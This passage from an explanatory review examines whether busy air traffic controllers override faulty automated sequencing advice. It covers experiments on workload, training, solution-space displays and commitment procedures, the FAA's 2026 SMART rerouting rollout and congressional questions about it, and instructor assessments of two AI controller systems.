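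| | Average with good advice | Average with poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 99 | 91 |
| High workload | 97 | 85 |
| Loss from being busy | 2 | 6 |

Being busy lowers scores three times as much when the advice is poor. This may simply be because participants make more of their own choices when they don't trust the tool, and they choose worse when rushed. The scores can't rule this out because they don't show how often participants took the recommended route or how many alternatives they inspected.

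Participants' own ratings are also inconclusive. After each flight, they rated how far they had relied on the recommendation on a scale of 1 to 10, averaging 5.14 at low workload and 5.16 at high workload. Woroch and colleagues report this as a statistically significant increase (p = .036), but a difference of 0.02 is far too small to explain much. At the end of the experiment, the same people rated how likely they had been to use a suggested route, and gave 4.75 for when they were not busy and 6.63 for when they were. Looking back, they believed they had relied on the tool more under pressure, although their ratings after each flight had barely differed.

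Participants' average confidence that they had picked a good route fell from 7.00 to 6.50 at high workload. Complacent people would presumably have stayed as confident as before, so the drop fits better with participants knowing that they were cutting corners and making worse choices.

The experiment's scoring may have made it sensible to cut corners. Anyone who took longer than four minutes lost 500 points, plus 10 more for every further 10 seconds. In a follow-up with the same task, scores ranged from 3,975 to 4,325 per scenario. That spread of only 350 points across five flights is 70 points per flight, equivalent to about nine and a half minutes of delay. Participants gained 50 points for answering a message promptly and lost 50 for answering late. A participant who valued all points equally would therefore do better to answer the message and take the second-best route than to search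 for the best one. Participants did put effort into the side tasks, and their accuracy on both was above 90%.

The follow-up also casts some doubt on the main result. Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, compared eight new novices with eight of the original participants, mainly to test a different way of teaching the task. Workload and the quality of the advice both still mattered, but the interaction between them was no longer significant (F(1,14) = 3.9, p = .069). Half of the data came from the first experiment, so this was not an independent replication, and chance could easily produce such a change with groups this small. It is fairly safe to say that high workload and poor advice are each harmful, but there is much less evidence that each makes the other's effect worse.

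### Imperfect conflict advice in heavier traffic

Imperfect tools did better in experiments on conflict advice. Woroch and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Trapsilawati, Qu, Wickens and Chen, in which software recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Participants did better with reliable advice than with unreliable advice, but even unreliable advice was better than none. The "unreliable" advice resolved the conflict without creating a new one 80% of the time.

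A related experiment, *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, varied the traffic directly. Twelve people worked in medium traffic and twelve in high traffic. Each person worked by hand, with reliable advice, and with two kinds of unreliable advice that differed in the time available before a secondary conflict. Compared with working by hand, the aid improved performance and lowered workload without reducing situation awareness.

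The delayed second conflict resembles a bad landing order because the advice looks fine at first and the problem appears later. When B has slowed down and C does not arrive on time, a busy controller has to remember why B was waiting.

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) extended this work to professional controllers, partly to test the "lumberjack" analogy, the idea that the more a tool automates, the worse its users perform when it fails. Advice on resolving conflicts helped both novices and professionals across different traffic loads, even when the advice was imperfect.

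These results suggest that busy controllers would not be better off without an imperfect tool, but they don't show that busy controllers catch its mistakes. Suppose controllers working by hand in heavy traffic solve 70% of conflicts properly, and the tool's advice is right 80% of the time. They could follow every recommendation, right or wrong, and still improve by ten percentage points. They would gain even more from following blindly as traffic increased, because they do worse by hand when they are busier.

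### Working controllers in overloaded sectors

The FAA tested conflict advice on working controllers in traffic well above normal limits. In Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, twelve certified controllers worked in pairs, each with a radar controller and an assistant, on two high-altitude sectors near Kansas City. During each 50-minute run, traffic rose steadily from about a third of the sector's alert level to 150% of it. (The alert level is the number of aircraft at which the FAA warns its traffic managers about a sector.)

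When a controller clicked on an aircraft's altitude, heading or speed, a menu ranked possible solutions and highlighted the best one. The tool was available to both members of the pair in some runs, only to the assistant in others, and to neither in the rest. Even without it, the menus used colour to show which options would lead to a conflict.

The tool sometimes ranked a wrong altitude first, a flaw that any controller could see. In this airspace, eastbound aircraft fly at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands, but the tool ignored this rule. According to Hah and colleagues, controllers who saw such a suggestion disregarded it and chose another altitude.

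Hah and colleagues timed one example. The controller opened the menu, decided against the suggested altitude after 13.5 seconds, picked 40,000 feet at 20.9 seconds and sent the instruction at 32.1 seconds. The researchers estimated that a correct suggestion would have saved about 20 seconds. If busy controllers just took the fastest option, they should have accepted the suggestion in a case like this.

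This is encouraging evidence that working controllers override visibly wrong advice, but the error was unusually easy to spot and reject. Controllers know the altitude rule by heart and can spot a violation by reading one number, whereas to see that B should go before C, they have to estimate two distances along different routes. They would also have needed special approval to accept a wrong altitude, but to reject a metering time they have to get the schedule changed. Workload could therefore make controllers less likely to reject doubtful sequencing advice even if they still override wrong altitudes.

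It is also unclear whether the controllers kept rejecting wrong altitudes at the busiest moments. Hah and colleagues did not analyse how controllers dealt with the solutions the menus offered, so they could not say whether acceptance rose with traffic. They found that radar controllers opened the menus an average of 27 times per run with the tool and 18 times without it, while their assistants opened them 33 times with it and 21 times without it.

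But opening a menu doesn't reliably show that a controller was seeking advice, because controllers also used the menus to enter ordinary instructions. A conflict warning was showing for only about a quarter of the radar controllers' menu openings, and the proportion was almost the same without the tool.

The controllers' comments suggest that they set the tool aside when busy. All of them rated it as useful, but some said it was less useful when they were very busy, and one said they did not use it to coordinate with other sectors at those times. Radar controllers reported difficulty using it in heavy traffic, and several participants complained that it took too many steps. But one controller liked being able to "quickly evaluate and act" when busy, and another thought people relied on the tool too much and scanned the radar less as a result.

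The menu counts offer a little support for this. Radar controllers opened the speed menus more often as traffic grew, except in the third quarter of the run. Hah and colleagues suggest that controllers went back to typing commands then because traffic was so heavy. They also warn that the controllers had too little training and were working in unfamiliar airspace with unfamiliar equipment. With years of practice, controllers might keep using the menus even in heavy traffic.

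*Optimization of Air Traffic Control Information Presentation (OAIP)* (Zingale, Woroch and colleagues, 2021) describes a later FAA simulation that included a tool much closer to an arrival manager. Sixteen working en route controllers handled moderate and busy traffic, sometimes alone and sometimes with an assistant. Their equipment included Time-Based Flow Management, the FAA's sequencing tool, which gave advice on speeds and on lengthening an aircraft's path. The radar controllers had more trouble managing traffic when it was heavy or when they worked alone. They made some use of the new tools, and overall use rose when they had an assistant.

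Controllers working alone used the tools less than those working in pairs, which is the opposite of what would happen if overloaded controllers turned to their tools for relief. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since two people have more opportunity to use a tool than one, but it suggests that using advice is itself a task, which a controller without help may drop. The half of participants with at least 15 years of experience reported more difficulties with the tools than the half with five years or less.

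### Which predictions survive

The prediction that busy people check less has the best support, but only if "check" means checking the advice. Pilots in Mosier's 2007 experiment searched less thoroughly under time pressure. But in the simulation by Willems and Heiney, data controllers looked back towards the radar more when traffic was heavier, though not necessarily to check the advice, and situation awareness still fell.

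A drop in checking could mean that the controller's attention has lapsed or that the controller has made a sensible choice. Woroch's participants could have neglected the alternative routes because the side tasks distracted them or because the side tasks were worth more. An experimenter could test this by raising the penalty for a bad route without changing the number of interruptions. Participants should then check more if they are choosing sensibly, but not if they are overwhelmed. Woroch's experiment can't provide this comparison because the points for a route were the same in all scenarios.

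None of these experiments shows that people give advice more weight when they are busy. MUFASA's controllers accepted more advice when busy, but they may just have become less particular about style, which would support the opposing view. Strickland's race model could measure a change in weight, but the participants in that experiment judged one pair of aircraft at a time and had no other work.

The prediction about a weaker plan is also untested. Claudatos found that controllers in heavier traffic missed fewer conflicts when software did the routine tasks, but the software left the planning to them. Nobody has recorded, at two levels of traffic, how often controllers follow a landing order they doubt.

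The controllers who set a tool aside when busy show that a heavy workload can reduce reliance on advice as well as increase it. The same controller might rely on the advice in a moderate rush and ignore it in an extreme one. An arrival manager is harder to ignore than a menu, though, because colleagues upstream may already have slowed the aircraft to fit the schedule. A controller too busy to look at the recommended order can still receive the traffic in that order.

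## Whether training and displays restore the override

A remedy that makes controllers look at the radar more should help those who fail to override the advice because they never looked, but it should do little for those who saw that the radar contradicted the advice and misjudged the conflict. Testing a remedy can therefore also test these explanations, as long as researchers record whether it changed looking, noticing, judging or acting.

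In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Experiments on training support a milder conclusion, that training can change how people use a tool, but often more narrowly than the trainers would want.

### Teaching people when the tool is weak

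In the rerouting experiment by Woroch and colleagues, eight of the sixteen novices saw three extra slides about the software. The software used either an algorithm designed for eastbound flights from San Francisco to Denver or one designed for westbound flights from New York to Chicago. Each worked well for the flights it was designed for and badly for the others. The trained participants kept a summary card, and before each scenario they learned which algorithm was in use and which direction the flights were going, so they knew whether to expect good advice.

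The training helped only at high workload, where the trained group scored higher (p = .010). At low workload the two groups scored about the same (interaction F(1,14) = 13.29, p = .003). They also scored about the same in scenarios without recommendations, so the trained group does not seem to have been more able to begin with.

The training may have improved judgement partly by making people follow the tool more often when its advice was good. Woroch and colleagues suggest that people who knew when to rely on the tool did not need to examine every alternative so thoroughly, which would save time on good advice as well. At the end, the trained group also rated itself as more likely to use the tool's suggestions, at 6.56 out of 10 against 4.81. The results don't show that trained participants rejected more bad advice. If that were the reason for the improvement, the training should have helped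 most when participants were busy and the advice was poor. The analysis found no such three-way interaction, although with sixteen people it could easily have missed one.

The untrained group learned little about the tool from experience alone. After every scenario, participants saw the scores of all the routes and which ones the tool had recommended, but the untrained group still rated the tool's performance at 5.46 when its advice was good and 4.75 when it was poor, compared with the trained group's ratings of 7.19 and 4.03.

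Knowing a tool's weak spots could matter a great deal for sequencing. In the earlier example, 2% of advisories were wrong, and a controller who noticed a discrepancy faced a 27% chance that the tool had made a mistake. Suppose now that most of the errors involve aircraft that have recently changed speed, because the tool sometimes keeps the old one. (The figures are again invented.)

| Out of 1,000 advisories | Recent speed change | No recent speed change |
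|---|---|---|
| Total | 150 | 850 |
| Wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong, with a discrepancy | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Right, with a discrepancy | 6.8 | 42.3 |
| Chance of error after a discrepancy | 67% | 10% |

An untrained controller can't tell which of the 67 odd-looking orders are wrong. Following all of them during a rush is about as good as overriding all of them, based on the earlier estimates of delay. A trained controller can override the orders that come after a speed change and follow the rest. This corrects 13 or 14 of the 20 errors but also overrides about seven good orders.

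This works only if somebody knows where the tool is weak. The researchers knew because they had built the weakness into their software, so they could print a description of it on a card.

How people learn the information may matter less, though the evidence is thin. Woroch and Zingale taught eight more novices from slides alone and compared them with eight who had practised with the software between slides. They found no evidence that the hands-on lesson improved task performance, except in the first practice scenario. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a useful difference.

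### Practising with a tool that fails

Warning people that a tool can fail has much less effect than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) ran another life-support experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke and then gave a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during practice.

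Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled most faults correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth, which was the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to catch the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |

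Practising with faults the aid missed clearly got students to look for faults themselves, but it helped only with that kind of failure. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, and the two groups did about equally badly. The training also didn't make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Those participants checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed rather than the whole tool. If a simulator exercise drops an aircraft from the arrival manager's list, controllers may learn to search for missing aircraft but still not question the landing order. Trainers would probably have to include wrong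 landing orders in the exercises to make controllers better at overriding them.

Students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who accepted it. But a fifth of those who made the wrong repair, only three or four people, had opened every reading they needed to refute the diagnosis. More checking would not have helped them, because they either failed to notice the conflict or misjudged it.

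The group that received only a warning improved sharply between the first and second missed faults, so one failure on the job helped about as much as two during practice. Controllers using an arrival manager may find out only in the simulator that they followed a wrong sequence.

The students who had practiced with failures opened 4.6 more readings per minute than the others, an increase of about a third. If each extra reading took a controller one second to check, the extra checks would take up nearly five seconds of every minute.

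Practice can also teach controllers to expect too many errors. Two failures in ten is a 20% error rate, and a trainer needs a rate near that to fit several errors into a session. At that rate, under the earlier assumptions about discrepancies, an odd-looking order would be wrong 82% of the time, so controllers would learn to override such orders. In service, with a 2% error rate, the same habit would overturn more good orders than bad ones. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling controllers how much the session exaggerates the error rate, though a stated number probably wouldn't outweigh the experience.

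### A display of safe headings and speeds

Displays may help controllers notice a contradiction more than training does, because they can make it easier to see. The solution space diagram is a circular chart that opens around an aircraft when the controller selects it. Each point on the chart represents a velocity, with heading given by the point's direction from the centre and speed by its distance. Two rings mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly. For each nearby aircraft, a triangle covers the velocities that would bring the two within 5 nautical miles of each other. An arrow shows the selected aircraft's current velocity. If its tip lies inside a triangle, the two aircraft are in conflict, and the controller looks for a heading or speed that moves the tip into clear space.

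The software finds each triangle in three steps.

1. It treats the other aircraft as standing still and considers only the selected aircraft's motion relative to it.
2. It finds the relative directions that pass within 5 miles. These form a wedge pointing at the other aircraft, with a total angle of 2 × arcsin(5 ÷ distance). The wedge is 60 degrees wide at 10 miles and about 14 degrees wide at 40.
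3. It shifts the wedge by the other aircraft's own velocity, which turns relative velocities back into headings and speeds the controller can assign.

The triangle therefore also shows the position the software is using for the other aircraft. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, used this to test whether people could catch advice based on bad data. Radar supplied the aircraft positions on the screen, but the aircraft's own broadcasts supplied the data for the triangles. In the faulty scenarios, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 miles behind its real one, so its triangle pointed to the wrong place. If the error is at right angles to the line between the two aircraft, the triangle is off by about 27 degrees when they are 15 miles apart, but by less than 9 degrees when they are 50 miles apart. The researchers say people can't see the mismatch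 beyond 50 miles.

The fault is similar to the one in the B and C example, since in both cases the advice is based on old data while the radar shows the actual situation.

The participants were sixteen students and staff from Delft University of Technology who already knew the diagram, and none had worked as a controller. All sixteen used the diagram, so the experiment can't show how much it helps. The researchers tested an added feature that let eight of the participants click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

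Software recommended either a way to resolve a conflict or a course to an aircraft's exit point. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation before the software carried it out. In scenarios with faulty data, three of the four recommendations were wrong.

In complex traffic, participants with the highlighting were better at naming the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with its data (p = .046). In simple traffic, the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that the highlighting helped participants notice the faulty data, but each group had eight people and this was one of many comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

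Better diagnosis did not lead to significantly more rejections of wrong advice. The simulator's design is a simpler explanation for this than a failure to act. Participants could steer an aircraft only after the software had given advice about it, and they gained control whether they accepted or rejected that advice. Ten of the sixteen used the buttons mainly to take over. They often accepted a recommendation and then did something else, so a log of button presses would record these overrides as compliance. Researchers studying arrival managers would also need to compare the recommended order with the instructions the controller gave.

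In simple traffic with faulty data, participants who had the highlighting also opened more diagrams and took longer to answer, although Borst and colleagues had expected it to save time. The researchers suggest that the display showed participants solutions besides the one the software proposed, which made them more likely to disagree with the software whether or not it was wrong. If so, a display built to help controllers catch bad advice could also lead them to reject more good advice.

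The diagram could expose the bad data, but it would not directly show controllers that a landing order is wrong. Both "B first" and "C first" keep the jets apart, so both can leave the arrow in clear space. The bad data would show in C's triangle, whose tip lies at the velocity the software uses for C. If the software used an old speed of 420 knots, the tip would be 420 knots from the centre instead of 250, and a controller who knew the diagram might notice.

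### Reasons, data and alternatives

Transparency is the extent to which a display shows the reasons behind an advisory and the advisory's limits. In *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, Zingale and Woroch (2019) advise the FAA's developers to show the factors behind a recommendation and the conditions in which it is more or less reliable. They acknowledge that research on such tools in air traffic control is limited. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, they draw on research in several fields to warn that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

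The B and C example suggests why the results could be so mixed. A display could explain the order by showing that C will arrive in 6.0 minutes and B in 7.2. This is the actual basis for the tool's order, and showing it makes the wrong order more convincing. If the display instead showed that the tool had assumed 420 knots for C, the controller could compare that with the 250 knots on C's radar label. Both displays are transparent, but the controller can check only the second at a glance.

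Designers could also show only an assessment of the situation, without a recommendation. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid identified the type of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but wrong information left pilots worse off than having no aid, especially when it came with a recommendation. An arrival manager might similarly show predicted times without an order. But a controller who ranked the aircraft by those times would still put C first, because the old speed has already distorted the times.

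Offering several options has a similar weakness. Zingale and Woroch recommend showing one option when the tool is reliable and several when it is not, partly on the basis of the 2017 rerouting experiment. That experiment supports only the first half of the advice. When the tool was reliable, participants scored higher with one recommendation than with three (p = .039). When it was unreliable, Woroch and colleagues wrote that three worked better, but the difference was not significant in their own test (p = .264).

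The experiment was a poor test of whether extra options keep people from following bad advice, because the unreliable tool never included the best route among its three. But as participants got busier, their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort rose less with three options than with a single recommendation.

An arrival manager would at least include the right order if it listed both possibilities for B and C. But it would calculate the delays from the same old speed:

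| Order | Delay the tool would predict | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|
| C first | 0.1 min to B | 4.2 min to B |
| B first | 2.5 min to C | None |

The tool would show the correct order but make it look 25 times as bad as the wrong one. Alternatives help most when a tool has ranked its options badly, but they don't protect against an error that affects all of them.

### Committing to an order first

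A supervisor could require controllers to enter their own sequence before the tool shows its recommendation. This should help them notice when the advice looks wrong, because they would have an expectation to compare it with. It would also help if controllers follow the advice because they depend on the tool for a plan, since a controller who rejected the advice would already have another one. And if advice works by suppressing the evidence for other answers, as in Strickland's model, it could not do this while controllers were working out their own sequence.

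For a whole sequence, though, committing first would defeat much of the tool's purpose. It would use up most of the nearly four minutes that the ordering tool saved Gronlund's planners, and an arrival manager revises its plan continually.

Committing to the order of a single pair would be quicker, and training could show controllers which pairs to choose. On the earlier assumptions about delays, routinely comparing an advisory with the radar was worth about 2.6 seconds. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time after a speed change, the comparison is worth about 15 seconds after such a change but only about 0.4 seconds otherwise. A controller could therefore reasonably spend ten seconds deciding the order of B and C when one of them has just changed speed, and skip this step at other times.

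The procedure would also produce many disagreements unrelated to errors. In the Korean landing simulation, people often departed even from their own earlier order. If a controller's own order differed from 30% of good recommendations, instead of the 5% that looked wrong in the earlier example, the chance that a disagreement meant the tool was wrong would drop from 27% to about 6%. The controller would soon learn to ignore disagreements, or would reject good advice out of attachment to their own order.

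Designers could reduce the disagreements by making the tool solve problems the way the controller does, which Westin studied as "strategic conformance", but such a tool is less likely to catch the controller's mistakes.

The comparison of West Point cadets with the public can't show whether committing to an answer first made a difference, because everyone answered before seeing any advice. A direct test would give the same wrong landing sequences to controllers who had first committed to their own sequence and to controllers who had not. It would also count the good sequences each group rejected.

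### Authority to act

Training and displays don't reduce the work of overriding the advice. A controller may know the tool's weaknesses, see on the display that it is using an old speed, and have a better order ready, but still follow the advice because changing the schedule means calling three colleagues.

Gaube and colleagues treat intervening as a separate requirement from monitoring. In their framework, people need to have the right information, detect it and interpret it correctly to monitor successfully. To intervene successfully, they also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible in the time available. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

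They turned the framework into a template that an organisation fills in for a particular system, and applied it to air traffic control and three other fields. The template covers who monitors the system, what signals those people receive, when they should intervene and what power they have to do so. They report that filling it in clarified, in all four fields, who was responsible for what and which technical and institutional support people needed. The template is a way to find gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether anyone overrode more bad advice as a result.

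When an arrival manager's metering times allow only one minute's tolerance, a controller may have the skill to put B first but not the authority. The facility could let controllers swap two aircraft without prior coordination when the swap delays nobody else, which would remove most of the burden of an override in the simple case of B and C. This would not help in a full queue, where moving B delays other controllers' flights.

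The training and highlighting experiments used novices, students and university staff, so they don't show how much working controllers would gain. Controllers already know much of what the novices had to learn, and they have stronger habits to change. Woroch and colleagues expect that experienced staff may need a different kind of training, to convince them that they can trust the tool in particular situations. The same controller may need both this training and failure practice, which has nearly the opposite aim.

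Gaube and colleagues also argue that real-time oversight is not enough. They propose another layer in which developers and other staff look for patterns across many cases and correct the system. If a controller who overrides "C first" can also report the old speed, and someone is responsible for finding out why the software kept it, later controllers may not need to make the same override.

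## Sequencing tools in real operations

None of the evidence described so far shows a working controller following a visibly wrong landing order with real aircraft. The experiments used simulated traffic, and the UK controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield interviewed talked mainly about tools that often raise false alerts. Measuring how often controllers do this at work requires records that are difficult to collect and interpret.

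### What an airport would have to record

An airport could estimate how often its controllers follow the arrival manager's advice by comparing the recommended order with the order in which aircraft landed, but the result would depend on which version of the list it used. Suppose the tool puts C ahead of B and the controller overrides it by letting B continue. As B pulls ahead, a tool that hasn't frozen the order may move B ahead of C in its own list. The final list would then match the landing order, and the comparison would miss the override. To detect it, the airport would have to save the list as it stood when the controller first had to act.

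During metering, FAA controllers must meet the assigned times to within a minute, so a high match rate also partly measures compliance with that rule. A mismatch may result from a pilot slowing down late or breaking off an approach, rather than from the controller's judgement.

Average delay is also a poor measure of whether controllers catch wrong orders. Suppose a new tool saves 40 seconds per flight when it is right, which is 98% of the time, and a wrong order adds seven minutes of delay if the controller follows it. If controllers catch every wrong order without adding delay, the average saving is 0.98 × 40 ≈ 39 seconds per flight. If they follow every one, it is 39 − 0.02 × 420 ≈ 31 seconds. The tool would look like a success in a before-and-after trial in both cases.

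Accident reports and incident databases contain only events that somebody thought worth investigating or reporting. A controller who follows "C first" delays one flight by about four minutes and breaks no rule. The case could still be recorded if the extra traffic then led to something worse. Researchers could therefore use these records to prove that controllers sometimes follow wrong sequences, but not to measure how often.

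### What SMART recommends

The FAA's new planning system, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), could produce more useful records because people pass its recommendations between offices and someone has to accept or reject them. The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that it would use it in the airspace of all 22 en route centers.

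The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing tools. SMART uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and the state of the airspace to predict, mainly before flights depart, where traffic will exceed capacity. It draws on 200 data streams, including controller staffing, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026).

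The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the press release that announced the contract, says that SMART will help the FAA and airlines agree on the best routes and on departure and arrival times. *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, adds that it can "sequence arrivals", but the FAA's own two descriptions don't mention a landing order. Before the launch, officials planned to start with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Jets 30 or 40 miles from the runway, like B and C, would be well below that.

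But changing a departure time can change the landing order. Suppose flight P is due at a merging point at 5:00 and flight Q at 5:03. SMART predicts congestion along P's route, so planners hold P at the gate for eight minutes. P now arrives at 5:08, five minutes after Q. The arrival manager lists Q first because Q is ahead, which matches what the approach controller sees on the radar.

If the predicted congestion never appears, P has been delayed eight minutes for nothing. The approach controller can't notice this, because everything on the screen is consistent and, by then, putting Q first is also the right order. Only people who saw the bad advice before P left the gate could have rejected it.

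### Who can reject a recommendation

The route from the software to the controller has several stages, which Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, sets out from the FAA's statement of 10 November:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and forward scheduling recommendations.
2. The national command center in Warrenton, Virginia, receives them and sends them to individual air traffic control facilities. (This center also runs reroutes, metering and ground stops across the country, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)*.)
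3. Managers at each facility decide whether to act on them.
4. Controllers handle the resulting traffic and remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

Accounts differ on who decides whether to accept a suggestion at the third stage. Pope reports that local managers decide, while BigGo Finance reports that local controllers do. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October the Transportation Department said only that "FAA personnel" have the authority, which could mean either group. The FAA's fact sheet makes controllers responsible for separation but doesn't specify who accepts a recommendation.

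The managers' version is better supported because two reporters independently describe the same chain from the FAA's latest statement. BigGo may have merged a manager's power to decide whether the facility adopts a new route or time with a controller's separate power to decide which instructions keep the aircraft safe.

The difference matters most when advice is wasteful but not dangerous. A controller who is responsible for separation can presumably refuse to turn an aircraft into another's path, even if a manager has accepted the advice. It is less clear whether that controller can refuse a reroute that is merely pointless. In October, lawmakers asked the FAA whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their facility's leaders have accepted it, and how the agency documents such overrides.

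When a manager rejects advice, it is also unclear how much of that advice came from a machine. The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* describes SMART as producing recommendations. But FAA officials quoted by General Aviation News said that aviation specialists use the platform to see future conditions and then make recommendations themselves. By the time advice reaches a facility, specialists in Washington have approved it and it has passed through the national command center. A local manager who doubts it has to disagree with colleagues, as the social explanation describes.

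### What 180 reroutes can tell us

The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, or between three and four a day. By the agency's account, the average rerouted flight saved 10 minutes and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel.

The FAA's announced results, as Ryan and Pope report them, don't include a rejection rate, and the number of reroutes isn't enough to calculate one. Local managers would have approved the same number of reroutes by accepting 90% of 200 recommendations from specialists or 10% of 1,800. The higher rate might suggest that managers approve nearly everything, and the lower rate that they dislike the tool.

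The average saving doesn't show that all the accepted advice was good either. If 170 flights saved 12 minutes each and the other 10 lost 24 minutes each, the average would still be 10 minutes. The saving also depends on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route. If that estimate comes from the same forecast as the recommendation, a bad forecast could make a reroute appear to save time when it didn't. For example, if SMART predicts a 15-minute hold on the original route that wouldn't have happened, and the new route takes five minutes longer to fly, the records would show a saving of 10 minutes instead of a loss of five.

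Even if all 180 reroutes were good, the sample is too small to show that bad ones are rare. If 1.7% of reroutes were bad, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 180 independent cases. Reroutes made on the same stormy afternoon aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Better records could answer some of these questions. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA tracks which recommendations people accept or override, and whether it enters them in its National Traffic Management Log. A useful entry would also give the reason for the decision and the forecast at the time. Reviewers could then examine accepted recommendations that turned out badly and check whether the manager could have foreseen the problem.

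### The request for a pause

The lawmakers' questions come from a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) asking the FAA to stop using SMART until the agency had explained its testing, training and oversight. They cited Parasuraman and Manzey's review as evidence that people rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked, and pointed to the shortage of controllers.

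The review supports the general worry, but its evidence comes from people who were monitoring automation or using its advice while doing other tasks. An overloaded controller is in a similar situation. A manager considering a reroute for a flight still at the gate may be under less pressure, though managers at short-staffed facilities are presumably busy too.

The complaint about training is more specific. According to the letter, several sources told the lawmakers that frontline staff heard about the launch only days ahead or not at all. BigGo Finance reports that the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, says the FAA did not consult it on the design, testing or implementation. If these accounts are right, the people receiving the advice had little chance to learn where SMART is weak before they had to act on its advice. The rerouting experiment by Woroch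 and colleagues suggests that they may be slow to learn this from experience alone.

The lawmakers also asked whether the Transportation Department had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI. They say federal policy requires testing before deployment, an assessment with independent review, and enough operator training for AI in that category.

The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation, running until 20 December, would come before any nationwide use. The FAA announced the expansion on day 50, and its announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, according to both Ryan and Pope. House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the rollout. Representative Don Beyer said, though, that a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works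 to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

Users can lose their doubts about a tool even if no one has shown that it deserves more trust. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who plan and follow flights, were sceptical when the airline introduced a similar decision aid. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of the airline says that it "took a while" to convince them that the software wouldn't make strange decisions, but that they then came round fairly quickly. Their acceptance alone doesn't show whether they learned that the software gives good advice or just got used to it.

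### How instructors judged two AI controllers

To count how often people follow bad advice, someone has to decide which advice was bad. Simple arithmetic is enough for B and C, but a queue of twelve aircraft or a reroute around a storm requires expert judgement, and experts may disagree.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of making such judgements. Two AI systems took exams from the basic course that NATS, a UK air traffic control provider, gives to trainee controllers. One, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew partly from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths that meet its safety constraints.

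Each system controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises in an invented en route sector. An instructor watched each run, graded several skills on a four-point scale and explained the grades in writing. A separate assessor then read the reports and gave a final grade for each skill. Hawk's developers revised the system after the first round and entered it again seven months later.

| System and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
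|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard | Met standard |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Below standard | Met standard | Met standard | Met standard |

The safety grades are the most useful result here, because both systems received poor grades even though neither let aircraft get too close. Falcon had no losses of separation, but in several situations it did not ensure that separation would last. Hawk also kept its aircraft far enough apart throughout, but an assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

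NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that stay safe even if the controller says nothing more. For example, if one aircraft has to climb towards another's level, the controller can first clear it to 1,000 feet below that level. A controller who clears it all the way up and expects to turn one of the aircraft later may never break the minimum separation, but is relying on a second instruction that could come too late. A computer that counted only losses of separation would have given both systems a perfect score.

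A study of landing orders would have the same problem, because a researcher who judged the orders by separation would find nothing wrong with "C first".

### How far experts agree

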